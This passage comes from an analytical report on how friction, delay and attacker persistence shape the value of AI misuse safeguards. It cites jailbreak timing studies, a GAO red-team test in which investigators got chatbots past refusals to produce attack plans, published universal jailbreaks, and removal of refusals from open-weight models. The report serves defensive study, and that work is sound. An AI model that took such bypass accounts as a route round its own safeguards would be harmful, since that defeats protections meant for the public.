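The agency compares the 0.6% with the 1.1% of teenagers who reported persistent hacking in a national survey, and concludes that its participants reoffended at about half the benchmark rate. This comparison is weak, as the analysts partly acknowledge. The survey relied on self-reports, while the agency counted only offences police could prove, which are a very small share of all hacking. The analysts also had no comparison group of similar people who never joined the programme. The records are consistent with most young hackers having short careers, but they can't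 show whether the programme shortened them.

### Boredom and leaving

Boredom is one reason these careers may be short. Ben Collier, Richard Clayton, Alice Hutchings and Daniel Thomas made this case in *Cybercrime Is (Often) Boring* (2020), drawing on interviews and on what people in the business wrote to one another. The four were at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which collects data from underground forums and chat channels.

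Their argument starts from a change in computer crime. People who want to attack a website no longer have to build the tools, because they can rent them. The rental businesses need a lot of dull labour to keep servers running, answer customers' complaints, deal with payments and replace whatever has broken. The work resembles a tedious office job, except that it is illegal and earns little respect from other hackers.

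People who came for excitement or status therefore end up doing work that offers neither, and some burn out. Collier and colleagues suggest that the police could use this. For example, taking down a service gives its operators more repairs to do, even if the service returns within days.

Boredom would probably make people more likely to quit as the novelty wears off. The worked example assumes a constant chance of quitting, so it would then overestimate how many people last through a long task. The Cambridge researchers showed that boredom drives some people out, but they did not measure how quickly it does so.

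Another Cambridge study, *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2024), comes closer to showing how long hackers stay interested. Anh Vu and colleagues examined what low-level hackers did after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Many commentators expected volunteers to play a large part in the war. The researchers collected records of about 358,000 website defacements, in which a hacker replaces a site's content, and 1.7 million denial-of-service attacks. They also read forum posts and a volunteer hacking group's announcements. The data ran from two months before the invasion to four months after it.

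Attacks on both countries and discussion of the war rose sharply, then fell away within a few weeks. Vu and colleagues concluded that these hackers played only a minor role and that analysts should distinguish them from the persistent, motivated groups that work with states.

Defacing a poorly protected site may take very little time, so somebody who took part for a few weeks could have spent only a few hours on it. The fall in total attacks also doesn't show how many people gave up hacking and how many returned to targets elsewhere. The study is still good evidence that a cause which excites thousands of people can hold their attention only briefly, and it avoids one problem with police data because it includes attacks by people who were never caught.

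### AI in underground forums

Criminals adopted generative AI more slowly and less eagerly than many people expected. The security company Sophos looked at several criminal forums for a January 2025 article and found that many members were still sceptical. Those who used AI mostly did so for routine work, such as sending spam and gathering information about targets.

The market had grown by the end of that year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that sellers on English- and Russian-language forums were offering several AI tools that each covered many parts of an attack. Sellers advertised almost every notable tool as helping with phishing. Their marketing resembled that of ordinary software companies, with claims about efficient workflows, free versions with advertisements, and paid subscriptions for extra features.

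Google's analysts expect these tools to help people with little skill or money attack more often and more effectively. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly advertisements. These show what sellers think customers want, but not how many people bought a tool, whether it worked, or how many buyers soon gave up.

The market suggests that some criminals who can't get help from a mainstream chatbot rent a tool whose seller promises it won't refuse. Researchers call this *displacement*, a blocked person's move to another tool, target or method. The replacement costs money, may be worse and could easily be a fraud, so the safeguard may still do some good. We expect the safeguard to deter a curious teenager more than a fraudster who can recover the subscription fee from the next victim, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

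Google also describes two groups of state-backed hackers, one linked to China and one working for Iran, that kept trying after its Gemini model refused their requests. Their persistence is unsurprising, because they have employers and don't need to enjoy the work. The Chinese-linked group obtained information that it could use in attacks. But the Iranian group's continued use of Gemini backfired when it asked for help with its software and revealed details of its own systems, which Google used to disrupt its campaign.

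These cases involve determined professionals, and Google chose to publish them because they were notable. As with the terrorist plots, anyone who gave up after one refusal is missing from the evidence.

### Skill as a poor guide to danger

Company safety frameworks classify attackers largely by skill and resources. Anthropic's own records give some reason to doubt that approach, at least for hacking. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these from a larger set because there was enough detail about what each user had done.

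The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The user's technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for only about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The number of techniques a user asked about was an equally weak predictor.

The kind of help users sought mattered more. Most wanted AI for preparation, and 69% used it to develop malicious software or other tools. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered, and their average risk score was nearly 10 points above the overall mean. Over the year, the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56%. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that increase.

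These results are weaker evidence against using skill than they may appear. The score measures how worried Anthropic's analysts were rather than how much damage anyone did. The sample also included only people who had done enough to be banned and leave a detailed trail, and a correlation can be much lower in such a selected group than in the whole population. The researchers add that removing skill from the score hardly changes the ranking of accounts, but this mainly shows that skill had little weight in the score.

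CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* covers a September 2026 Anthropic report on operations the company had disrupted. Those responsible included a Russian-aligned spy, criminals linked to ShinyHunters, two Chinese undergraduates and a lone hacktivist who targeted European political parties. Anthropic concluded that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation. The company selected these cases because they were unusual, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical.

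If skill is becoming a weaker guide, persistence might replace it, but we can't measure persistence from the 832 accounts because Anthropic did not report how long each person kept trying or who stopped before the ban. The record also ends at the ban, so it doesn't show what the person did next. Using a wide range of techniques is no longer a sign of dedication either. The median user asked for help with 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues say might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago.

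AI may also reduce how much persistence an attack requires. In one ShinyHunters case, the criminals took more than 2,100 cloud access tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. These tokens let software into an account. If agents take over the tedious parts of an attack, fewer attackers may quit out of boredom than when the Cambridge researchers described this effect.

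### How each motive might respond to an obstacle

People motivated by profit, status or grievance should respond differently from one another when something blocks them. Researchers have measured parts of this, but claims about how each motive affects a person's response to AI safeguards are almost entirely inference.

| Motive | Likely response to an obstacle | What researchers have measured | What remains inferred |
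|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Compares costs, then changes tool or target, or stops when the work no longer pays | Sellers advertise AI tools for crime on underground forums | How many blocked users would switch and how many would stop |
| Status | Enjoys a hard puzzle but drops dull work that impresses nobody | Young offenders named challenge and recognition as motives in a few debriefs | That a difficult safeguard attracts these people and a tedious one puts them off |
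| Grievance | Keeps the same target and looks for another way to harm it | Of 49 known saboteurs, 84% wanted revenge, and 31% got in after losing access | How fast anger fades, and whether a refusal calms or provokes |

Profit-seekers are the easiest attackers to divert, though not necessarily to stop, because almost any victim with money will do. A safeguard on one tool or target may only send them to another. An aggrieved employee wants to hurt a particular company or manager, so switching targets would defeat the purpose. This leaves the employee with fewer alternatives when one route is blocked, but also with a reason to keep looking for another.

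For status-seekers, the kind of obstacle may matter more than its size. They can boast about beating a safeguard that has defeated everyone else, and a developer that advertises its filter as unbeatable may attract people who like a challenge. Waiting in a queue or filling in a form earns no admiration. If this reasoning is right, five hours of tedious steps would deter more status-seekers than five hours of interesting problems, but no experiment has compared the two.

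Money can also keep people doing work they find boring, as it does in ordinary jobs. But profit does not guarantee persistence, since some of the operators in the Cambridge research burned out even though they were running businesses. A small criminal service may earn too little to make up for the tedium.

Mixed motives make all of these predictions less certain. In the 2005 study, 57% of the saboteurs had more than one motive, and the panel on the anthrax letters attributed both revenge and a wish for recognition to Ivins. A person who starts because of anger may continue because other hackers admire the result or because it begins to earn money.

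A developer usually can't see a user's motive. A fraudster, a bored teenager and a dismissed engineer may all type the same request, and each has a reason to hide why. But the developer can observe what the person does after meeting an obstacle, such as whether they leave, return the next day or open another account. Researchers could use records of this behaviour to start estimating persistence directly instead of guessing it from motive.

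## Friction: which attackers extra effort stops

An obstacle that only adds effort stops a limited set of people. Suppose someone has ten hours of work left on a harmful task and a safeguard adds five. The safeguard stops only people who would work for ten hours but give up before fifteen. Those who would quit sooner wouldn't have finished anyway, and those willing to work longer will still finish. The safeguard's effect depends on how many attackers are in that range, which is why the earlier formula gave such different results for casual and committed attackers.

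If the AI does most of the work, the range of effort left to the attacker starts close to zero. Many people seem to give up at around that level of effort, at least on things they don't much care about. The clearest measurements of this come from research on internet censorship, not crime.

### Small obstacles in Chinese censorship

The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that the Chinese government controls information largely by making it tedious to reach, and only rarely by punishing readers. It blocks many foreign websites, but people can reach them with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Finding a VPN that works takes some time, and using it may require a small fee. Roberts calls this inconvenience friction and compares it to a tax.

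In a 2015 survey, only about one in twenty urban residents said they used a VPN to reach blocked websites. Most of the others said they had no need to, didn't know how or found it too much trouble, and very few mentioned fear. VPN users tended to be younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics. Although everyone faced the same obstacle, it mainly stopped people who had little interest in the blocked sites.

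William Hobbs and Roberts studied a sudden block in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram in mainland China, where many people had been using it freely. The number of people posting from China fell by roughly half. The block stopped many casual users, but many of the others got VPNs, which also gave them access to every other blocked site. They then joined Twitter and Facebook, which the government had blocked for years. A developer may run a similar risk if it suddenly withdraws help that users rely on.

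Friction may be only part of the reason few people use VPNs. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to a tool for bypassing censorship. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news sites. Removing the cost made little difference because the students weren't interested. When the researchers also temporarily encouraged students to read foreign news, many kept reading it afterwards.

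The Instagram case is a better guide to attackers because those users had all wanted the service enough to join, and about half still stopped using it. But they could easily share photos on a Chinese app instead, and probably few of them wanted Instagram as badly as an angry person wants revenge. We expect the same obstacle to stop a smaller share of people with a grievance.

### What blocked offenders do next

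Someone who gives up on one route may take another. Criminologists have studied this displacement for decades, because it is the standard objection to locks, cameras and other measures that make a particular crime harder. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009). The evaluations contained 574 observations that could have shown displacement, and 26% did. In 27%, crime also fell in places or forms that the measure didn't cover. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall count, the displaced crime was generally smaller than the reduction.

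These percentages show how often displacement occurred, not how much crime moved. Evaluators also tend to look at nearby streets and similar offences, so they would miss a burglar who took up fraud. Displacement is probably more common among chatbot users than among burglars, because opening another chatbot takes seconds.

Determined offenders seem more likely to switch. Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero analysed 1,101 attempted hijackings between 1931 and 2003 in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005). New attempts became less likely after airports introduced metal detectors and put police at checkpoints. But the policies they studied significantly reduced only hijackings without a terrorist motive, such as those by people who wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba.

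Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993) that hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell and assassinations increased. The two studies use different data and reach different conclusions about whether terrorists hijacked fewer planes, but neither suggests that metal detectors made terrorists give up violence. The detectors also raised the risk of arrest, so we can't attribute their whole effect to added effort.

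### The takedown of paid denial-of-service sites

The market for paid denial-of-service attacks resembles AI misuse more closely, since it offers online tools to many young and unskilled customers, with subscriptions starting at a few dollars a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened after police in several countries began seizing these services' web addresses. The team included the Cambridge researchers who had found that running such services is boring.

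| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on number of attacks | Fell by 20–40% for up to six weeks | No clear effect |

Most of the services that returned in December kept nearly the same address, often changing only the ending, and operators announced the new one in their chat channels. Yet the new sites settled at about 5,000 visits a day, compared with 20,000 to 25,000 for the old ones. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80–90%, although these rounded figures imply 75–80%. Having to find a new address may have been enough to put off many customers. But police had also made arrests, posted warnings on the seized pages and set up fake services, so fear probably kept some customers away.

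In May, visits to the sites that had returned fell by 70% but recovered within two weeks. Vu and colleagues think the December seizures had left a "smaller and more committed user base". If so, most of the people an obstacle of this size could deter had already left.

The number of attacks recovered much faster than the number of visits. New services may have picked up the customers, or attackers may have used other methods. The two biggest services, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that such sites report, survived both waves. Many of the lost visitors may also have launched few attacks. Attacks often dip around Christmas, so the takedown may have caused less than the full 20–40% drop.

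An AI developer could easily overestimate a safeguard's success when most blocked users never come back, because the few who move elsewhere may have caused most of the harm.

### Expert hours and novice hours

The most direct measure of friction in AI safeguards is how long experts take to defeat them. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares tests of two systems, released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. Testers defeated one system's safeguards in ten minutes with a jailbreak that was already public, but needed more than seven hours for the other because they had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to do the same. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined up to October 2025.

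Developers protect some subjects much better than others. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, cites AISI figures of five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

AISI's latest published timing is less precise. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its July release and found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks, often "within hours". OpenAI had given the testers access that ordinary users don't have, which probably made them faster.

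Friction can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards reliably. It reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. AISI had already found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, so withstanding this test doesn't mean that a model can't be broken.

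None of these figures describes a person who gives up after one or two refusals. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* comes closer, because it estimates the chance that a model's safeguards break within a single try. Its November 2026 estimates for chemical weapons were 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, someone would need about 12 tries for an even chance of success with Neon and about 50 with Astra. Real tries aren't independent, because people learn from a failure or keep repeating a method that doesn't work.

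Cisco's tests of 15 models suggest that attackers do much better when they can learn from failures. Geller's *Leading AI models are more vulnerable to malicious prompts than vendors claim* reports that, depending on the model, attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time with one prompt and 8% to 88% of the time when the attacker could adapt over several turns. Part of a safeguard's apparent strength therefore comes from assuming that the attacker stops after one message.

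The table applies these times to the earlier worked example, in which casual attackers give up after five hours on average and committed ones after 500. It shows the share of each group that would have finished without the safeguard but gives up with it. The last row assumes, for illustration, that a novice takes five times as long as an AISI expert.

| Added effort | What it corresponds to | Casual attackers stopped | Committed attackers stopped |
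|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Using a jailbreak that is already public | 3% | Less than 0.1% |
| 7 hours | An expert finding a new jailbreak | 75% | 1% |
| 35 hours | A novice finding a new jailbreak | 99.9% | 7% |

The percentages are only illustrative, but an increase from ten minutes to seven hours would probably stop an attacker who is willing to spend only an evening.

### The GAO test

In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked the public chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that each chatbot produced feasible information in less than 12 hours. The requests triggered safeguards every time, including refusals and suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They checked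 the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO randomly assigned each platform one of two attack scenarios and ran the experiment only once on each. Four successes in four runs are too few to estimate a success rate. If the true chance of success were 50%, all four runs would still succeed about 6% of the time. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test.

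About 9% of the casual attackers in the worked example would keep trying for 12 hours. The comparison is rough because 12 hours is an upper limit on all the time spent getting a plan, including time spent on ordinary questions. GAO didn't report how much of it was spent trying to get past the safeguards. It also notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. A frightened or angry novice might well be slower than a professional investigator and, unlike the investigators, would still have to carry out the plan.

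GAO says the information wasn't new, but the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The safeguards therefore offset only a small part of the time the AI saved. Even with them in place, someone willing to spend only two days on planning could now finish work that used to take weeks or months.

Some chatbots add no friction. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten by posing as teenagers planning violence, and eight helped, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said a user could go from a vague violent impulse to a more detailed plan within minutes. Safeguards that take several hours to get past on the best-protected systems don't slow people who use the others.

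Young attackers aren't always impulsive. The 16-year-old who stabbed classmates in Finland had spent months refining his manifesto and plan with a chatbot, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He may have worked on them for only a few hours each week, but he kept returning to them, and one frustrating session with the chatbot would probably not have ended his interest.

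### Published jailbreaks

The calculations so far assume that each attacker has to beat the safeguards alone. But if someone publishes a working universal jailbreak, everyone else can copy it. AISI's ten-minute result measured this situation, because it was the time taken to find and apply a jailbreak that someone else had published. In the worked example, the safeguard would stop 3% of casual attackers after publication, down from 75%.

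When attackers can share ways around a safeguard, its protection depends less on the typical attacker than on the most persistent person willing to share. That person may not want to hurt anyone. A hacker who enjoys hard puzzles and wants admirers has reason to spend weeks defeating a safeguard and then post the method. A violent person who would never have spent an hour on the problem can then use it.

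People quickly start looking for weaknesses in new AI systems. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* mentions researchers who claimed to have bypassed a new system's safeguards one day after its release. Kahn reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch in June 2026.

Developers can patch a jailbreak once they learn of it, so the published version stops working for people who try it later, but this restores friction only until someone finds and shares another. OpenAI said it had worked on reproducing and mitigating the jailbreaks AISI found in GPT-5.6, but it didn't specify the fixes, so their strength is unclear. AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks, and Stanislav Fort, founder of the AI security company AISLE, told Fortune that such patches block specific attacks but not the whole category.

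Some jailbreaks can be copied by pasting a message, while others take practice and a good understanding of the model. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in November 2026. Its criteria include how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, its scope, and the capabilities it unlocks. Ease of deployment is probably the most useful of these for judging the effect on low-persistence actors, because it determines how much effort a jailbreak still takes for someone who copies it.

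### Open-weight models

An attacker can also avoid a protected model by using an open-weight one, which anybody can download and run. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people with few resources can remove the refusals from these models and switch off any additional monitoring. Developers can't patch copies already on other people's computers. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

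Attackers who switch from a closed model to an open one usually get a somewhat weaker model. AISI's trends report cites outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If only the newest closed models have a capability, safeguards can therefore hold attackers back for some months, after which an open model may offer it too. AISI calls this gap an "adaptation buffer", because defenders can use it to fix weaknesses before the capability becomes cheap and widespread. Once an open model is good enough for a task, the safeguards on closed models affect only people who don't switch to it.

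Many people may not switch to a different model, because they would have to know that the option exists, and running a large model takes suitable hardware or a paid service. Some of the denial-of-service customers didn't follow their services to a new address, even when it was nearly identical to the old one. But attacks rebounded after six weeks, so defenders shouldn't rely on this friction for long. An attacker who has decided to spend months on a project can surely spend a day setting up a different model.

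### What friction costs everyone else

Safeguards also slow down people who mean no harm. A security professional who asks a model to find a flaw in her company's software may type the same words as a criminal who wants to break in. If the model refuses, she loses time, uses a worse tool or leaves the flaw unfixed.

Friction stops whoever has less patience for the task, and in computer security that may often be the defender. Someone who looks after a small charity's website might have twenty minutes to check whether it is vulnerable, while a criminal expects to be paid for getting in.

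How much this matters depends on how many harmless requests the safeguard catches. Suppose a million legitimate users share a model with the hundred attackers from the worked example, where five hours of friction reduced completions of the short task from 17.8 to 9.6. If the safeguard wrongly delays 1% of the legitimate users by ten minutes each, they lose about 1,700 hours in total, or roughly 200 hours for each attack prevented. That delay is well worth it to prevent an attack that would have killed someone, but not one that would have defaced a website. If the safeguard delays 20% of legitimate users, they lose about 4,100 hours for each attack prevented.

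AISI notes that developers may find it easier to block a type of misuse that has few harmless applications. This may partly explain why safeguards against biological misuse are stronger than those against hacking. Few people have a good reason to seek help with a biological weapon, but thousands of professionals look for software flaws every day.

A model could score perfectly on safety by refusing everything, so a fair test also has to count refusals of harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Such scores don't show how much time people lose when they are wrongly refused, or whether they try again.

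The US government's response to a jailbreak has had the most drastic consequence so far. After Amazon researchers discovered the jailbreak, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the model underneath it. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everybody.

### The argument over modest friction

The security writer Miessler (2026), in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, defends small obstacles by comparing chatbots to shops. Handguns and fentanyl are available all over the world, he writes, but grocery stores don't display them beside the snacks, because people sometimes have violent or self-destructive thoughts that pass. He wants popular chatbots to decline to help people act on such thoughts and to ask what is going on. He strongly supports open models and concedes that other models will help anyway,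 but he argues that help with violence shouldn't be the default for billions of people.

In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger thezvi reaches a similar position from the observation that people do far less of something when it becomes even slightly annoying. His main example is sports gambling in the United States, where participation rose sharply once people could bet on their phones. He would let determined gamblers find a way to bet but not make it easy. Against serious attackers, he argues, a complete defence is far too expensive, and it is better to add enough friction that they don't bother.

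He also thinks friction is bad by default, because the time it wastes benefits nobody. If an obstacle is necessary, he would prefer one that serves another purpose, such as a payment that goes to someone. By this reasoning, a chatbot would do better to use an identity check that a professional passes once than a refusal that she meets every day.

The best-known argument against obstacles that attackers can bypass is security technologist Bruce Schneier's *Beyond Security Theater* (2009). He argued that a government wastes its money if it spends billions protecting trains and terrorists then bomb a shopping centre. He preferred to spend on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the target is. The same reasoning applies to a safeguard on one chatbot when an attacker can download another model. The objection is stronger because AISI has broken every system it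 tested.

Schneier's argument is convincing for the organised terrorists he had in mind, who had time to choose a target. The hijacking research supports him there, and Boko Haram's trained users got past refusals in much the same way. His argument is much less convincing for someone who is angry in the moment and won't look for a second chatbot. Miessler's argument holds if a fair number of such people exist. The censorship and denial-of-service studies make that plausible, though neither measured people planning violence.

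Miessler's comparison overstates his case in one respect. A shop that moves its handguns behind a counter can expect them to stay there, but a published jailbreak removes the friction for every user at once. Modest friction takes little enough effort to be worth adding to quick, harmful tasks, as long as developers keep repairing it. They shouldn't count it as protection against a group that has months to spend.

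## Delay: when waiting changes an attacker's mind

A safeguard can also make people wait. Someone who must wait three days for approval to use a model has no extra work to do in that time, so a low tolerance for dull tasks doesn't matter. The wait can still prevent an attack if the person changes their mind or someone else notices the plan and steps in.

Delay and friction don't necessarily stop the same people. A week's wait would hardly have bothered the dismissed information officer who hacked his old company several years later, though a long and tedious obstacle might have put him off. Someone in a rage might work through the night to get past a filter, but might no longer want to attack after a few days' wait.

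A wait also matters less if the attacker has other things to do in the meantime. Someone planning a two-month project can apply for access on the first day and work on other parts of the project until access is granted. Five hours of added work, however, would take time away from the rest of the project.

### How fast intent fades

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wish to do harm fades at a steady rate, so that half of a group gives it up in every period of length h. After a wait of length w, the share who still want to go ahead is:

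2^(−w/h)

If intent halves every day, a three-day wait leaves one eighth of the would-be attackers. If it halves every year, 99.4% remain.

| Intent halves every | Left after 3 days | Left after 7 days | Left after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 12.5% | 0.8% | Almost none |
| Week | 74% | 50% | 5% |
| 30 days | 93% | 85% | 50% |
| Year | 99.4% | 98.7% | 94% |

Suppose 95 of 100 people are of the first kind and five are of the last. About 17 would still want to attack after three days, six after a week, and five after a month. A one-week delay would therefore give a developer nearly all the benefit, and a longer one would mostly annoy legitimate users.

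Real anger is less regular than in the formula. A person who calms down on Tuesday may get angry again on Friday, when his account is already open. The formula counts everyone who drops the idea as permanently deterred, so it overstates the effect of a single wait on people whose anger returns.

### Waiting periods for handguns

The best evidence on short waits comes from American laws that make people wait, typically two to seven days, between buying a handgun and receiving it. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) used every change in these laws between 1970 and 2014 to compare trends in deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with trends in other states over the same years. They estimated that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17%, or roughly 36 deaths a year in an average state. They also estimated a 7–11% fall in gun suicides,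 but this result did not hold when they allowed for a separate long-run trend in each state.

States choose when to pass gun laws, so something else might have changed at the same time. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a new five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. They again found a 17% fall in gun homicides. Killings without guns did not change significantly, so there was no sign that people had switched to other weapons. However, a 2000 study of the same law by Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook found no clear effect on homicide. Luca and colleagues attribute their clearer result to correcting the classification of 16 states.

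A 17% reduction seems high for a law of this kind. *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (2019), a Bureau of Justice Statistics survey of American prisoners, found that about 90% of those who had a gun during their offence had not obtained it from a retail source. A waiting period on retail purchases can't directly delay these people.

Koenig and Schindler (2023), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, found a much smaller effect. They studied the six months from late 2012, when a presidential election and the Sandy Hook school shooting raised demand for guns across the country. Handgun sales rose less in states that already had a purchase delay, and homicide rates there were about 2% lower by comparison. This figure covers all homicides during a short surge in sales, so it isn't directly comparable with the 17%.

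In an earlier version of the paper, Koenig and Schindler (2018) put the gap in sales at 14% but found no matching gap in internet searches about buying guns. About as many people seem to have been interested in a gun in the states with delays as in those without, but fewer bought one. The extra killings in the states without delays tended to start with an argument, and most of the extra female victims died at home.

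These details suggest that the waits did more than let murderous anger cool. Many of the buyers probably had no plan to hurt anyone when they first considered buying a gun. The delay discouraged some of them from buying, so they had no new handgun within reach when a quarrel broke out later.

*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* gives a less encouraging estimate. From the fifth year of a waiting-period law onwards, gun homicides were 0.99 times what they would otherwise have been, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.14. That interval excludes a 17% reduction, which would be 0.83.

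In *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), RAND weighed these conflicting results and found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides. In the final edition of its review, which covers 207 studies, RAND (2026) was more confident than before that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides. These laws require buyers to get a licence first, which involves waiting, paperwork and a background check, so researchers can't attribute any reduction to the delay alone. The same problem affects the 17% figure, because Luca and colleagues counted some permit systems as waiting periods, although they report that the effect wasn't limited to states with those systems.

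A wait of a few days therefore probably prevents some deaths from impulsive acts, but the evidence on homicide is consistent with anything from almost no effect to a one-sixth reduction in gun killings.

Longer waits may prevent more suicides. In *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) estimated that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 12% and that each additional day reduces them further, as we would expect if intent fades with time. They also found that when states repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5% and other suicides rose by 12.6%. Repealing a gun law has no obvious way of increasing suicides by other methods, so other things were probably changing in those states, and some of the 12% may have other causes too.

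### Sudden decisions

Research on suicide prevention helps explain how such a short wait could save anyone. For *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters* (2001), Thomas Simon and colleagues interviewed 153 young people in Houston who had survived nearly lethal attempts. About a quarter said they had acted less than five minutes after deciding to. For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues asked 82 patients a similar question, and nearly half said they had made the attempt within ten minutes of first thinking of it.

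*Etiopathogenesis of Suicide* argues against treating suicide as impulsive. People who die by suicide have typically thought about it for weeks, months or years, and impulsive attempts tend to be less lethal. Both accounts could be right, because Simon and Deisenhammer could interview only survivors, who may have been more impulsive than those who died. A person can also wish to die for years and then decide to act within minutes. A delay may outlast the moment of decision without easing the distress behind it, so it helps most if the person gets support in the meantime.

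Anger at other people can be just as brief. David Card and Gordon Dahl found in *Family Violence and Football* (2011) that men's violence against partners at home rose by about 10% when the local professional football team unexpectedly lost. The increase came mostly around the end of the game. But hitting someone takes no preparation, and the intent behind a planned attack can last longer. In the FBI study, most of the shooters whose planning time was known had planned for a week or more, so their intent had already lasted longer than a three-day wait.

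### From a gun shop to a chatbot

Delaying a chatbot's answer should prevent fewer attacks than delaying a gun purchase, unless the attack depends on the model's help, as some hacking does. A waiting period for guns withholds the weapon itself, but a chatbot mostly supplies advice, and an angry person who has to wait for advice may attack without it, perhaps using something already in the kitchen.

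Arnold and Priestley estimated that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by about 5%, according to ICPSR's summary of their study, *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026). The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. If the option of driving to another state weakens a waiting period, the option of opening another chatbot in a few seconds should weaken an AI provider's delay far more. A delay would work best for an ability that only a few well-protected models have.

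The gun laws also apply to each purchase, whereas an AI provider that checks new accounts usually checks each one only once. Someone who opened an account last year for homework help faces no wait when he loses his temper. To give him time to calm down, the provider would have to recognise the dangerous request and delay its answer.

Finally, long attacks already give people time to reconsider. Someone whose intent halves every day won't finish two months of laboratory work, whether or not a company delays the first answer. An imposed delay matters most where AI has made serious harm quick, because the work no longer takes long enough for people to change their minds.

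Koenig and Schindler's finding about impulsive buyers may carry over to AI misuse better than cooling off does. A company that makes people wait for its strongest hacking tools may put off some who apply on a whim, with no target in mind. They then wouldn't have the tools if a dispute with an employer or a friend later turned nasty. Nobody would count these cases as prevented attacks, because the applicants weren't planning one when they gave up.

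### Time for other people to act

Delay can also stop attackers who never waver, because it gives relatives, moderators and the police longer to notice a plan. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that somebody has a 1% chance each day of discovering and stopping a plot. Adding three days would stop 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3%, of the plots that would otherwise have escaped notice, and adding 30 days would stop about 26%. If attackers' intent halves only once a year, loss of intent would end about 0.6% of plots in three days and about 6% in 30. With these numbers, delaying committed attackers would stop several times as many plots through discovery as through loss of intent.

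Delay can expose an attacker only if there is something to discover. More than half of the shooters in the FBI study had revealed their intentions, but a disciplined group may reveal nothing. The wait also has to postpone the attack, which it doesn't do if the attacker spends it on other preparations that were needed anyway.

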